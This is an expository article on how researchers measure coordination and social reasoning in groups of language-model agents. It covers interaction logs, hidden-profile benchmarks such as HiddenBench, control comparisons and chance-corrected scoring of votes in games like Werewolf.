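# Measuring coordination and social reasoning in groups of language models from their interactions

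## What groups of language models record and what can be inferred from it

Developers and researchers now run language models in groups, where copies of one model or different models work on a task or play a game together. The members send messages, cast votes and edit shared files, and the software that runs them can log all of it. Researchers use these logs to ask whether a group coordinated and whether its members reasoned about one another.

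A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. It becomes an agent when engineers run it in a loop, in which software shows the model a description of its situation, reads the message or action the model produces, carries it out, and shows the model the result. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this software the harness. The harness writes the prompts, calls the tools and stores the history. The model retains nothing between calls, so an agent's memory is whatever text the harness includes in the prompt.

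Agents form a group when their actions affect one another or a common outcome. A run is one complete episode, from the opening instructions to the final answer or the end of the game. The group's designer decides when each agent acts and what it sees. Agents may take turns or act simultaneously, and messages may go to everyone or to a single recipient. Some groups end with a vote. Others exchange no messages and work by editing the same files, so each agent sees the others' work only as changes to those files. Often every agent is the same model with a different name and different instructions, which complicates most inferences about the group because copies of one model share habits.

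The interaction trace is the time-ordered record of a run's messages, votes, and actions, and of what each agent could see at each point. Researchers can easily forget to log what each agent could see, but without that record it is hard to tell which facts an agent could have used.

### Two runs with the same score

Suppose four agents must choose one of three suppliers, Ash, Birch or Cedar. Each starts with a private note. Agent 1 knows that Cedar delivers fastest, agent 2 knows that Ash failed its safety inspection, and agent 3 knows that Birch cannot deliver before June. Agent 4, described in everyone's instructions as the scheduler, knows that the goods must arrive by April. Cedar is the right choice. Here are two invented runs.

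| Step | Pooling group | Copying group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent 1 tells everyone that Cedar is fastest | Agent 1 proposes Cedar to everyone |
| 2 | Agent 2 tells everyone about Ash's failed inspection | Agent 2 agrees |
| 3 | Agent 3 privately asks agent 4 for the deadline | Agent 3 agrees |
| 4 | Agent 4 privately answers: April | Agent 4 agrees |
| 5 | Agent 3 tells everyone that Birch would be too late | No message |
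| Vote | Four votes for Cedar | Four votes for Cedar |

Both groups get full marks. Running them again with agent 1's note changed to favour Birch would show the difference between them. The pooling group would still have the facts that rule out Ash and Birch, while the copying group would probably choose Birch.

One trace can show only that agent 1 probably influenced the vote. Agents 2, 3 and 4 agreed after agent 1 spoke, but each might have voted for Cedar anyway, because of its own note or a preference for the name. The rerun with a changed note distinguishes these possibilities. The private messages show that agent 2 never saw the April deadline, only agent 3's conclusion that Birch would be late, so it would be wrong to credit agent 2 with checking the dates.

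### Coordination and social reasoning

Coordination means that agents' actions fit together in a way that serves a common outcome, however this comes about. Social reasoning means inferring what other agents know, believe, want or will do, and using the inference to act. Social reasoning depends on theory of mind, the ability to represent the mental states of others. Psychologists test this ability in children with false-belief stories, in which a character leaves the room, somebody moves a toy, and the child must say where the character will look for it. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) reports that recent models pass many such tests but that small changes to the wording still cause errors. For groups, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) proposes testing agents as they interact, by having each agent bet on what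 the others will do next and a monitor compare the bets with what happens.

Song and colleagues also define "explicit social reasoning" as the capacity of AI systems to plan and solve complex tasks together. That definition is too broad. Any success at a joint task would count as social reasoning, but systems can coordinate without it.

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 301 people and 16 language models to name any city, any colour or any letter of the alphabet, among other things. In one version of the task, they only had to give a valid answer. In another, they earned a reward only if their answer matched an unseen partner's, and in a third only if it differed. People were paired with other people, and each model with an independent copy of itself. The measure is the share of pairs that gave the same answer.

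| | No reason to match | Matching pays | Differing pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Language models | 58% | 72% | 27% |

Habit accounts for much of the models' 72 per cent agreement, but not all of it. Most of that agreement was present even when no partner was mentioned. Copies of Gemma 3 27B agreed 92 per cent of the time when they had no reason to match, 92 per cent when matching was rewarded, and 93 per cent when matching lost them the reward. Nothing in the model's choices suggests that it took account of a partner. Most of the other models did respond to the incentive. Asked for any positive number, the models chose the number 1 in 5.8 per cent of answers when they had no reason to match and in 78.8 per cent when they did.

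*Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite case, social reasoning without coordination. Two agents chose between options A and B for 15 rounds, and each earned 5 points in every round in which their choices differed, for a maximum of 75. They could see each other's previous move but could not talk, and every game began with both choosing the same option. Some agents had an extra step in their harness in which they predicted their partner's next move before choosing, assuming that the partner was not predicting anything itself.

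Two predictors together scored 0. After each clash, each expected the other to switch, so both stayed where they were and clashed again. Mu and colleagues compare this to two drivers on a narrow road who swerve to the same side. Two agents that made no predictions also scored 0, but a predictor paired with one such agent scored the full 75. The score depended on whether the two agents' depths of reasoning fitted each other. The effect is strongest when the game has two options and the models behave almost deterministically. With three options and more randomness in the models' output, two predictors averaged about 54.

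### Three levels of claim

Someone reading a trace can therefore make three kinds of claim, each stronger than the last. An event claim is that something happened, such as agent 3 asking agent 4 for the deadline. A coordination claim is that the agents' actions combined to help produce the outcome, as when the pooling group assembled facts that no member held alone. A reasoning claim is that agents acted on inferences about one another, for example that agent 3 asked agent 4 because it had worked out that a scheduler would know the deadline.

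A claim about an event needs a complete trace and, if someone has to classify the event, a label that different readers apply in the same way. A single label can still combine different behaviors. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) counts 300 traces in which agents either ignored a relevant tool result or piece of evidence, or did not share it with those who needed it. Overlooking information and failing to share it would need different remedies.

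A claim that agents coordinated needs a comparison. The simplest is the chance baseline, the score a player would get by choosing at random among its permitted options. Four agents choosing at random among three suppliers would all choose the same one in 1 run out of 27, and would all choose the right one in 1 out of 81. Beating those odds is weak evidence of coordination when the four are copies of one model, because they share the same model prior, meaning the answer or habit a model has from training before it receives any messages from other agents. If the model favours the name Cedar, four copies will agree on Cedar without communicating.

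A null comparison deals with this. It is the same measure computed on data from which the claimed effect has been removed. An analyst can shuffle messages between runs, so that nobody is answering anybody, or can use a condition in which the agents have no reason to coordinate. Ballestero and colleagues' first column is a null comparison of the latter sort, and it changes how their result looks. Models matched more than twice as often as people when matching paid, 72 per cent against 31. Measured from their own starting points, though, the models gained 14 percentage points and the people 17. (The models had less room to rise, so this does not make people the better coordinators either.)

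A claim that an agent reasons about the others needs evidence that its behaviour depends on what they know or intend. In the supplier example, an experimenter could make agent 2 the scheduler, tell all the agents, and check whether agent 3 now asks agent 2 its question. If agent 3 still asks agent 4, it may just have a habit of asking whichever agent is last on the list.

The reasoning that many models write out before they answer may not be a reliable substitute for such tests. When Ballestero and colleagues told models that their partner was an identical copy, or "another person", the models wrote quite differently about the partner but made much the same choices as before. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) also studied matching games, in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, and found that settings that make a model reason at greater length did not improve its coordination.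 One model often wrote increasingly elaborate rationales and then fell back on a choice such as the first option in a randomly ordered list. An agent may also predict its partner correctly and still fail to act on the prediction.

### From message slots to language models

Researchers collected interaction traces long before language models existed. In his doctoral thesis, *Some Effects of Certain Communication Patterns Upon Group Performance*, Leavitt (1949) seated groups of five students around a table with partitions between them. Each student had a card with five symbols, only one of which appeared on all five cards, and the group had to find it by passing written notes through slots. By blocking slots, Leavitt could restrict communication to a circle, a chain, a Y or a wheel with one person at the hub. Each note card matched the colour of its sender's booth, so every message could be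 traced to its sender. Leavitt collected, labelled and counted the messages.

He also calculated that five people need at least eight messages to solve the puzzle, four to bring the information to one person and four to send the answer back. In their best trials, the wheel groups used eight messages, while the circle groups averaged 19.6. The person in the most central position usually became the leader. Because the students came from the same pool and had the same puzzles, these results are early evidence that a group's performance can depend on who can send messages to whom, as well as on its members. Experiments in the 1950s, including those reported in *The Impact of Certain Communication Nets Upon Organization and Performance*, investigated this further.

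In 2010 interest shifted to whether groups have a general ability of their own. Woolley and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, a range of tasks from visual puzzles to negotiation. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and a single statistical factor accounted for about 43 per cent of the variation in scores. This factor correlated only weakly with members' average intelligence (0.15). Some groups wore electronic badges that recorded who spoke when, and those in which a few people dominated the conversation scored lower on the factor (a correlation of −0.41). Groups scored higher on it when their members had more "social sensitivity", which the researchers measured with a test of reading emotions from pictures of eyes.

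Attempts to replicate this finding have had mixed results, which is a reason for caution in repeating the work with language models. *g versus c*, a review covering 1,359 groups, found that all attempts to reproduce the factor by Woolley and affiliated co-authors had succeeded, while every attempt by independent researchers had partly or completely failed. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* raises a separate doubt about the eyes test: people often score near the top, so the test does little to distinguish between them. This is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. False-belief stories pose the same problem when used to test language models, which may have been trained on hundreds of them.

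Many studies of groups of language models appeared in 2023. Park and colleagues built a simulated society of agents in *Generative Agents*, and others used hidden-role games, in which some players conceal whose side they are on. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023) had models play Werewolf in *Exploring Large Language Models for Communication Games*. *Hoodwinked* (2023) is a text game modelled on Mafia in which one player is a killer and the survivors vote on whom to banish. They banished the killer in 55 per cent of games with a discussion before the vote and in 33 per cent of games without one. The games without discussion are a null comparison, and the gap is decent evidence that talking helped the group. It does not establish that any player detected a lie, since players could produce the same gap by reporting what they had witnessed.

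### Why single-model tests may not be enough

Early research on language models mostly examined one model alone or with a human user. In *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*, Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026) argue that studying models this way cannot fully explain how groups of them behave, because some behaviour arises from interactions among the agents and with their social setting. Applied to testing, this leads to the hypothesis that a model could pass every test on its own and still fail in a group, because some failures happen between agents, such as when one agent does not pass on a fact or two agents work from different assumptions.

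*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, summarises a 2025 study in which Cemri and colleagues examined seven popular multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks. The groups often did barely better than a single agent. Cemri and colleagues read the traces and sorted the failures into fourteen types. In one breakdown, about 37 per cent of failures were misalignments between agents. According to *ToMAS* (2026), such misalignment persists after designers repair other parts of the system. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a benchmark on which agents were competitive when common knowledge was clear but struggled as tasks required more theory of mind.

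These failures may not all come from poor coordination. The largest share in the same breakdown, about 42 per cent, came from specification and system design, such as vague roles or missing stopping rules, which are mistakes by the people who built the groups. Song and colleagues trace group failures partly to weaknesses in the individual models, such as poor working memory. Agents that cannot do arithmetic will get a sum wrong however well they communicate. There would be clearer evidence of a coordination failure if a single agent could solve a task when it held all the information, but a group of the same agents failed when the information was split among them. Psychologists use the hidden-profile task to make this kind of comparison.

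## Designing a task that separates group failure from individual failure

In a hidden-profile task, the members of a group have enough information between them to find the right answer, but the facts they all share point to a wrong one. Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the design in 1985 to study how people pool what they know. A 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod found that human groups in these tasks talk much more about facts everyone has than about facts only one member has. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) adapts the design for language models in HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 tasks.

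The designer chooses at least three options, including one right answer and one decoy, then writes shared facts that make the decoy look best and, for each agent, one private fact. Together the private facts must rule out every option except the right one, and removing any one of them should leave the answer open, so that the group needs all its members. Each agent receives the shared facts and its own private fact in one shuffled list. The designer doesn't mark the private fact or tell the agents that their lists differ. To find the right answer, an agent has to consider that the others may know something it does not.

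### The evacuation task

In one HiddenBench task, four agents play community leaders who must decide where to evacuate their village. There are seven shared facts and four private ones.

| Destination | Facts all four agents have | Facts only one agent has |
|---|---|---|
| West City | The route is a bridge over the river; hotels are ready with supplies | The river is just below the bridge (agent 1); a dam upstream is about to release water (agent 2) |
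| East Town | The route is a tunnel; the town offers shelter and volunteers | A supply truck was heading to the tunnel (agent 3); a massive fire blocks the truck (agent 4) |
| North Hill | The routes are a driveway and walking trails; the school is usable but lacks privacy; a mudslide blocks the trails | None |

North Hill is the right answer, though it looks the worst of the three on the shared facts. Agents 1 and 2 can rule out West City only by combining what they know, which is that the water is already close to the bridge and that the dam will raise it. Agents 3 and 4 can rule out East Town in the same way, because the truck was on its way to the tunnel and a fire has stopped it. That leaves North Hill, where the driveway is still open.

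The agents vote, take turns sending messages of one or two sentences, and then vote again. In a separate condition, which Li and colleagues call the Full Profile, an agent receives all eleven facts at the start and votes without discussion. This is a full-information control, in which a single agent has all the information spread across the group. It lets an experimenter check whether the task is too hard for an individual agent.

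On three tasks of this kind, GPT-4.1 agents chose the right answer in 0.8 per cent of votes before discussion and 23.3 per cent after. Random choice among three options would be right 33 per cent of the time, so the very low score before discussion is a sign that the shared facts mislead as intended. Chance is a poor baseline for these tasks, because the score after discussion was still below it even though discussion clearly helped.

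Li and colleagues' materials also include a version of the story in which West City is the right answer. Running both versions would be an easy way to guard against a model prior, such as a preference for one of the place names.

### How much of the gap discussion closes

A better yardstick is the distance between what agents achieve alone with partial facts and what they achieve with all the facts. The share of this gap that discussion closes is

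(post − pre) / (full − pre)

where *pre* and *post* are the accuracy before and after discussion and *full* is the accuracy of the full-information control. For GPT-4.1 on the three tasks, this is (0.233 − 0.008) / (0.733 − 0.008), or about 31 per cent.

| | Pre | Post | Full | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, three tasks | 0.008 | 0.233 | 0.733 | 31% |
| Human groups, three tasks | 0.125 | 0.385 | 0.604 | 54% |
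| Gemini-2.5-Pro, 65 tasks | 0.217 | 0.671 | 0.981 | 59% |

The human figures come from 96 people whom Li and colleagues recruited online and put in groups of four, with 15 minutes to chat by text. Each person earned a dollar for a right answer and another if the whole group was right. The human groups closed more of the gap than GPT-4.1 did, but their gap was smaller because people with all the facts were right only 60 per cent of the time. Reporting all three scores alongside the ratio lets readers see this difference.

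The ratio is unreliable when the full-information control scores poorly. In *Consilience*, Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) generated a set of group travel-planning tasks. Averaged over 12 models, agents scored 0.254 before discussion, 0.498 after it and 0.366 with full information, which gives a ratio of 218 per cent. Agents given every fact were still wrong most of the time, so those tasks do not separate group failure from individual failure. To avoid this problem, Li and colleagues describe a model as strong at collective reasoning only if its control score is above 0.8 and its ratio is above 0.4.

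### Results on HiddenBench

GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of the 65 tasks. Li and colleagues had it produce 200 candidates, ran each ten times with GPT-4.1 agents, and kept those that agents got right at least 80 per cent of the time with all the facts and at most 20 per cent of the time with only some of them. They wrote three more tasks by hand and adapted five from studies of people. The thresholds apply only to votes before discussion, so they do not guarantee that discussion will fail.

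Across 15 models, groups were right 30.1 per cent of the time after discussion, while single agents with full information were right 80.7 per cent of the time. Gemini-2.5-Pro gained the most from discussion and GPT-5-Nano gained nothing. The GPT-5 variants did well with full information, but in groups they did little better than the smaller GPT-4.1-Mini. For a few models, the average overstates how much of the failure comes from working in a group. The lowest-scoring model was right only 43.5 per cent of the time with full information, so it would fail many of the tasks in any group.

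Li and colleagues then varied the conditions, mostly with GPT-4.1 on the three original tasks. Accuracy stayed low even with longer discussion, at 0.108 after 5 rounds, 0.200 after 10, 0.233 after 15 and 0.133 after 20. Li and colleagues suggest that accuracy dropped at 20 rounds because long discussions reinforce a wrong consensus, but the margins of error for 15 and 20 rounds overlap, so the drop may be noise.

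Larger groups seemed to do worse. Discussion raised accuracy by 0.348 in groups of three, 0.250 in groups of four and only 0.006 in groups of seven. However, groups of different sizes worked on different tasks, with only five tasks for each size above four, and groups of six did better than groups of five. A cleaner test would divide the same set of facts among more and more agents.

Instructing some agents to disagree had opposite effects on different models. One dissenter among four agents raised accuracy from 0.233 to 0.492 with GPT-4.1 but lowered it from 0.889 to 0.306 with Gemini-2.5-Flash. Assigning a dissenter has little benefit when the agents already share their facts with each other.

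### Failing to share facts and failing to combine them

A group can fail a hidden-profile task because its members never mention the private facts, or because they mention them and draw the wrong conclusion. To find out which, Li and colleagues had their harness add everything each agent knew to its first message, so the agents no longer chose what to share. On 18 tasks, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 0.037 to 0.926, and Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 0.173 to 0.982. The agents could combine the facts once they had them, so most of the failure came from not sharing them.

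Having an extra agent summarise the disclosed information after every round helped less, with GPT-4.1 reaching only 0.241. A summary cannot include a fact that nobody has mentioned. Gemini-2.5-Flash reached 0.713 with the summaries, which suggests that its groups had been mentioning more of the facts and then losing track of them.

A milder change worked nearly as well as forced disclosure. In the structured exchange protocol, each agent spends two rounds sharing one or two relevant facts of its own choosing and giving one reason why the leading option may be wrong. It then summarises the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty, and votes. GPT-4.1's score rose from 0.037 to 0.800 on the same 18 tasks, and the scores of two Gemini models rose to between 0.72 and 0.75.

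The direction of these results is convincing, but the size of the increase may not hold across the whole benchmark. GPT-4.1 started at 0.037 on these 18 tasks, whereas in the group-size test it scored 0.321 after ordinary discussion on the 58 tasks with four agents. Either the 18 tasks were unusually hard for it or some setting differed.

Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, distinguish three possible failures: the message format can't carry the necessary information, the sender selects the wrong facts, or the recipient uses them incorrectly. In one of their examples, one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered and another knows which one arrived. Neither can tell whether they match, so each correctly reports a probability of 50 per cent. Exchanging those probabilities doesn't help the agents, but exchanging the connector types gives them the answer.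 On 60 test cases that compared orders with products, combining the agents' probabilities gave 44 right answers, and forwarding the specifications gave 60. A group limited to votes and confidence scores could therefore fail even if each member reasoned perfectly.

Chu and Shen also found failures by the recipient. They gave an agent running Qwen3.5-27B a complete table of 1,024 entries, and it looked up the right entry in 22 of 25 cases. With a higher limit on its reasoning text, it was right in all 25. A sender that knew which entry the recipient needed could send only that entry, and the lower limit was then enough.

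### Agents that know their information differs

One objection to HiddenBench is that its agents fail to share information because they haven't been told that their briefings differ. An agent that assumes everyone has the same briefing has no reason to repeat it, and that assumption would be reasonable in most settings where people use these models. If the objection is right, telling the agents that their information differs should remove most of the failure.

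Li and colleagues ran this test with GPT-4.1 on the three original tasks.

| Instruction to the agents | Accuracy after discussion | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 0.233 | 31% |
| Reason step by step | 0.222 | 30% |
| Notice that agents' information differs | 0.367 | 50% |
| Share all your information | 0.467 | 63% |

The objection is partly right. Telling the agents about the difference helped, and asking them to share everything helped more, but asking for more careful reasoning had no effect. More than a third of the gap remained even when the agents were told directly to share. This was a small test of one older model, and three tasks are too few to estimate the remaining gap precisely.

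The structured exchange protocol further complicates the objection. It tells agents to exchange facts and question the leading option, but never that their information differs. GPT-4.1 did well with these instructions. The agents seem to lack the habit of pooling facts without being asked, more than the ability to do it, and the 30.1 per cent figure is best understood as a measure of that habit. The figure is more relevant to a developer who gives agents only a general instruction to discuss than to one who knows that each agent has different files and can tell them so.

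Some later studies include the notice by default. The hidden-profile prompt in *CollabSim* (2026) warns participants that others may have information they lack. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, tell each agent on HiddenBench that every participant has one private piece of information and that the answer may depend on it. Their agents gained a lot from discussion, but they also had a labelled list of their private facts and a space in every reply for sharing one, so the gain cannot be attributed to the notice alone. Scores from these versions are not comparable with Li and colleagues' scores, and a careful experimenter would run the task both with and without the notice.

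### Newer models and methods

Li and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier, but later models still do poorly in ordinary discussion. Babu and colleagues ran 12 models on HiddenBench with agents speaking in a fixed order. DeepSeek-v4-Pro scored 0.077 before discussion, 0.431 after it and 0.954 with full information, so discussion closed about 40 per cent of the gap between the first score and the last.

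Babu and colleagues also built a controller that manages the discussion. After each message, every agent reports how likely it thinks each option is. The controller uses these reports and the transcript to decide whom to ask next and what to ask for. It may ask the agent that disagrees most to explain itself, or the agent that has spoken least for a new fact. It supplies no evidence of its own. Average accuracy across the 12 models rose from 0.26 with the fixed order to 0.83 with the best controller. Removing the controller's option to ask the quietest agent for facts reduced performance the most, which fits the finding that undisclosed facts are the main obstacle.

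For 11 of the 12 models, at least one version of the controller matched or beat the full-information control. A full-information control is therefore a useful reference point but not an upper limit on performance. An agent that receives every fact at once may overlook some of them, and a discussion that introduces them one at a time may be easier to follow. The exact margin is uncertain because, judging by the reported fractions, the controller's scores appear to cover 45 tasks and the other scores all 65.

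He, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, compared several ways of communicating on HiddenBench, using groups of four Qwen3.8-27B agents.

| What the agents do | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Post freely on a shared message board | 0.369 |
| Debate for two rounds | 0.688 |
| Debate for three rounds, with a hint that the facts are split | 0.841 |
| See everyone's facts, with comments attached | 0.881 |
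| Forward only their own private facts | 0.959 |
| Full-information control with the same computing budget | 0.942 |

The last two scores differ by about one task in 65, so they are effectively equal. The debate with the hint also had an extra round, so we can't tell how much the hint contributed. The difference between facts with comments and facts alone is more informative. Agents in debates tend to send conclusions drawn from partial facts, and the others adopt them. He and colleagues show a case in which another agent's argument misled even an agent that had every fact.

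As in the forced-disclosure test, the agents that forwarded facts did not have to work out which of their facts were private. Their high score shows that a good procedure can nearly eliminate the failure, not that newer models have learned to consider that other agents may have different information. None of these results comes from the strongest proprietary models of late 2026.

### A single agent with the same computing budget

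Four agents that talk for several rounds use much more computation than one agent that answers once. If the group does better, the extra computation may be the reason, since a single model also improves when it answers several times and takes the most common answer.

He and colleagues deal with this by converting a group's cost into a number of independent agents. They count the tokens, or short pieces of text, that the group produces and divide by the average number that one agent needs to answer alone. If a lone agent produces 1,000 tokens and a group produces 6,000, the group's budget is six agents. They then compare the group with a single agent, with a majority vote of six agents that never communicate, and with the probability that at least one of those six is right. If each lone agent has a probability *p* of solving a question, the probability that at least one of *n* agents solves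 it is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

and the benchmark score is the average over questions. With *p* = 0.2 and *n* = 6 this is 0.74. No method of choosing among independent answers can do better, because it can only choose a right answer if somebody gave one. A group that does better must have produced right answers through what its members exchanged.

When every agent sees the whole question, groups rarely pass even the easier comparisons. Four Qwen3.8-27B agents that debated graduate-level science questions scored 0.899, no better than a single agent, while using about four times as much compute. He et al. tested three earlier group methods with a smaller model on six benchmarks of this kind, and none beat the equal-budget vote on any of them. Claims that discussion improves reasoning on ordinary questions are therefore not worth much without a comparison to an equal-budget vote.

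On hidden-profile tasks, beating a vote among independent agents is too easy a test, because agents with partial facts mostly vote for the decoy, and adding more of them does not help. The relevant equal-budget comparison is with the full-information control. Fact forwarding matched that control using the budget of about six lone agents, while the debate with the hint used the budget of eleven and still fell short.

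Two groups can differ in more than the amount of computing they use. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* cites an argument by Ao and colleagues that when one design also has more tools, longer transcripts or more retrieved documents, its advantage may come from the added information. To address this, the study uses the same model, tools and prompt template in every design and reports total computing as one of its results. Experimenters comparing ways of communicating can do the same.

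### Group composition and the unit of analysis

A group of identical copies is the simplest to start with, because one full-information control covers every member. A mixed group may behave differently. Babu and colleagues found that their controller still worked when the agents ran different models, but that groups of weak models were still limited by how well their members could extract evidence. Each model in a mixed group needs its own control. Otherwise, an experimenter might blame communication for a failure that one weak member would have produced alone.

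The scoring rule matters too. Li and colleagues normally report the average share of agents that vote correctly, which measures what the members concluded. They sometimes also report whether a majority votes correctly, which measures what the group would have done. When they prompted GPT-4.1 agents to be very argumentative, 25.8 per cent of votes were right but no group reached a correct majority.

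Whichever rule the experimenter uses, the unit of analysis should be the run, not the vote or message. If four agents talk to each other and all choose East Town, their votes are not independent evidence. Suppose four agents do a task ten times, are unanimous every time, and are right in three of the ten runs. Treating the 40 votes as independent gives a standard error of about 0.07 for accuracy, while treating the ten runs as the data gives about 0.14. Mansuri and colleagues found that rounds from the same task were correlated in their data, and that intervals that allowed for this were much wider.

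Runs of the same task are also related. Ten more runs of the evacuation task would better estimate how often a model solves that task, but would add little about hidden-profile tasks in general. For a general claim, the number of tasks matters more, and the uncertainty should be calculated across tasks, as He and colleagues do by grouping their results by question. The small number of tasks is the main weakness of Li and colleagues' three-task tests.

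### The minimum event log

The final votes are enough to calculate the scores above, but not to find out why a group failed. The interaction trace should also include at least the time, sender, recipients and content of each event, what the sender had seen by then, and each agent's private vote before discussion. Here is part of an invented log for the evacuation task.

| Time | Sender | Recipients | Content | What the sender had seen |
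|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Agent 1 | None (private vote) | West City | Shared facts; river level |
| 0:00 | Agent 2 | None (private vote) | East Town | Shared facts; dam release |
| 0:10 | Agent 1 | Agents 2, 3 and 4 | Proposes West City because its hotels are ready | Nothing new |
| 0:20 | Agent 2 | Agents 1, 3 and 4 | Agrees to West City | Agent 1's proposal |
| 5:00 | Agent 2 | None (private vote) | West City | All messages |

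Agent 2 knew about the dam, never mentioned it, and changed its vote after agent 1's proposal. Someone reading only the messages would just see two agents agreeing. If agent 2 had reported the dam and agent 1 the river level, and the group had still chosen West City, the fault would lie in how the agents used the facts.

Mansuri and colleagues compute two rates from logs of this kind. The pooling rate is the share of rounds in which the group shares enough facts to determine the right answer, and the utilisation rate is the share of those rounds in which the group answers correctly. In the paper's hidden-profile task, groups almost never succeeded without sharing enough facts, so accuracy was roughly the product of the two rates. GPT-4o-mini pooled more of the decisive facts than newer reasoning models did, but used them less well. The reasoning models tended to share facts that supported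 their own choice. Two groups with similar accuracy could therefore need different fixes.

Private votes during the discussion are also useful, because agents sometimes publicly support an answer they would not give in private. A model that gives both answers in a single reply tends to keep the private one consistent with the public one, so Mansuri and colleagues ask for the private answer in a separate call. That call shows the agent the same information and tells it that nobody in the group will see its answer. They still treat the private answer as a measurement of what the model says under those conditions, not as proof of what it believes.

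## Scoring votes against chance

A vote names an option in a hidden-profile task and another player in a hidden-role game, where the rules determine whether that player was an opponent. Hidden-role games secretly divide the players into a small team whose members usually know one another and a larger team whose members know only their own roles. The larger team must identify its opponents from what they say and do.

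In Werewolf, also known as Mafia, the werewolves secretly choose a player to kill each night. Each day the survivors talk and then vote to remove one player. The villagers win by removing every werewolf, and the werewolves win when there are as many of them as remaining villagers. One villager, the seer, can learn one player's role each night.

In The Resistance, two of the five players are spies. A leader proposes a team for a mission, everyone votes on whether to approve it, and the members of an approved team secretly play a success or a fail card. One fail card makes the mission fail, and the first side to win three missions wins the game. Avalon is a version with extra roles. One good player, Merlin, knows who is evil but must hide this knowledge, because the evil side can still win at the end by identifying Merlin.

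In Chameleon, every player except one, the Chameleon, sees a secret word. Each player gives a clue about the word, and then the players discuss the clues and vote on who the Chameleon is. A Chameleon who is caught can still win by guessing the word, so the other players need clues that show they know it without giving it away.

Votes in these games are easy to score. Each one is a name or a yes or no, so nobody has to interpret it, and the harness can check it against the players' recorded roles and mark it correct or incorrect. A vote may not show what the player believes, though, since players also vote to protect themselves or to go along with the others.

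### Working out the chance rate

*SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) puts 22 social games, six of them hidden-role games, into a common harness. Ten language models played 4,588 runs. In the hidden-role games, one model played every seat on one team and a different model played every seat on the other.

SocialGym's version of Werewolf has six players, two of them werewolves. With everyone alive, a villager can vote for any of the other five, so a random vote hits a werewolf 40 per cent of the time. If a villager has died, the rate rises to 2 in 4, or 50 per cent. If the village has removed a werewolf instead, it falls to 1 in 4, or 25 per cent. An analyst should therefore calculate the chance rate for each vote from the players alive at that moment, and then average the rates. In SocialGym the average falls between 39 and 43 per cent, depending on how each model's runs went.

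A small model called Gemma3-4B cast 137 votes as a villager and hit a werewolf with 36 per cent of them. Its chance rate was 42 per cent. To decide whether the difference means anything, He and colleagues use a 95 per cent Wilson interval, which gives a range of plausible values for the model's true hit rate:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of votes and *z* is 1.96. The interval always stays between 0 and 100 per cent, unlike the simpler rate plus or minus two standard errors, and it works reasonably well with few votes. For Gemma3-4B it runs from about 28 to 44 per cent. This range includes the 42 per cent expected by chance, so the votes are compatible with random choice, and also with voting somewhat worse than chance.

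The formula treats the 137 votes as independent, but they come from only 27 runs of about five votes each, and votes from the same run tend to agree, as they do in hidden-profile tasks. If the correlation between two votes in the same run were 0.5, the 137 votes would carry about as much information as 45 independent ones, and the interval would widen to about 23 to 50 per cent.

Resampling by run avoids having to guess the correlation between votes in the same run. The analyst draws 27 runs at random from the original 27, allowing repeats, keeps all the votes from each run drawn, and calculates the hit rate minus the chance rate. The analyst repeats this several thousand times and takes the middle 95 per cent of the results as the interval. If the villagers in each run always vote together, the results will vary more from draw to draw and the interval will be wide.

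### Which models vote better than chance

These are the village votes for all ten models in SocialGym, including those of the seer.

| Model | Votes | On a werewolf | Chance | Day 1 | Day 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 151 | 77% | 39% | 73% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 149 | 76% | 41% | 72% | 85% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 149 | 67% | 42% | 67% | 68% |
| Gemma3-27B | 147 | 65% | 41% | 60% | 74% |
| Qwen3-32B | 137 | 63% | 40% | 59% | 74% |
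| Gemma3-12B | 160 | 59% | 40% | 55% | 62% |
| Gemma3-4B | 137 | 36% | 42% | 42% | 16% |
| Qwen3-4B | 119 | 37% | 43% | 45% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 120 | 35% | 43% | 38% | 33% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 125 | 16% | 43% | 20% | 5% |

Six models clearly beat chance, but the four smallest did not. The six did better on the second day, when they could use earlier votes and the seer's findings. The second-day figures are less certain because they are based on 19 to 47 votes per model and come only from runs that lasted that long.

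Qwen3-1.7B's 16 per cent is far below chance, which is odd because a model that can't tell who the werewolves are should score close to chance. This may be because SocialGym counts a vote for a dead player as a miss, while the chance rate assumes a vote for someone alive. A model that loses track of who is still playing can therefore score below chance. Qwen3-1.7B also seemed confused when playing a werewolf, casting 36 per cent of its votes against its own partner. A skilled player might occasionally do that to look innocent, but GPT-5-mini never did.

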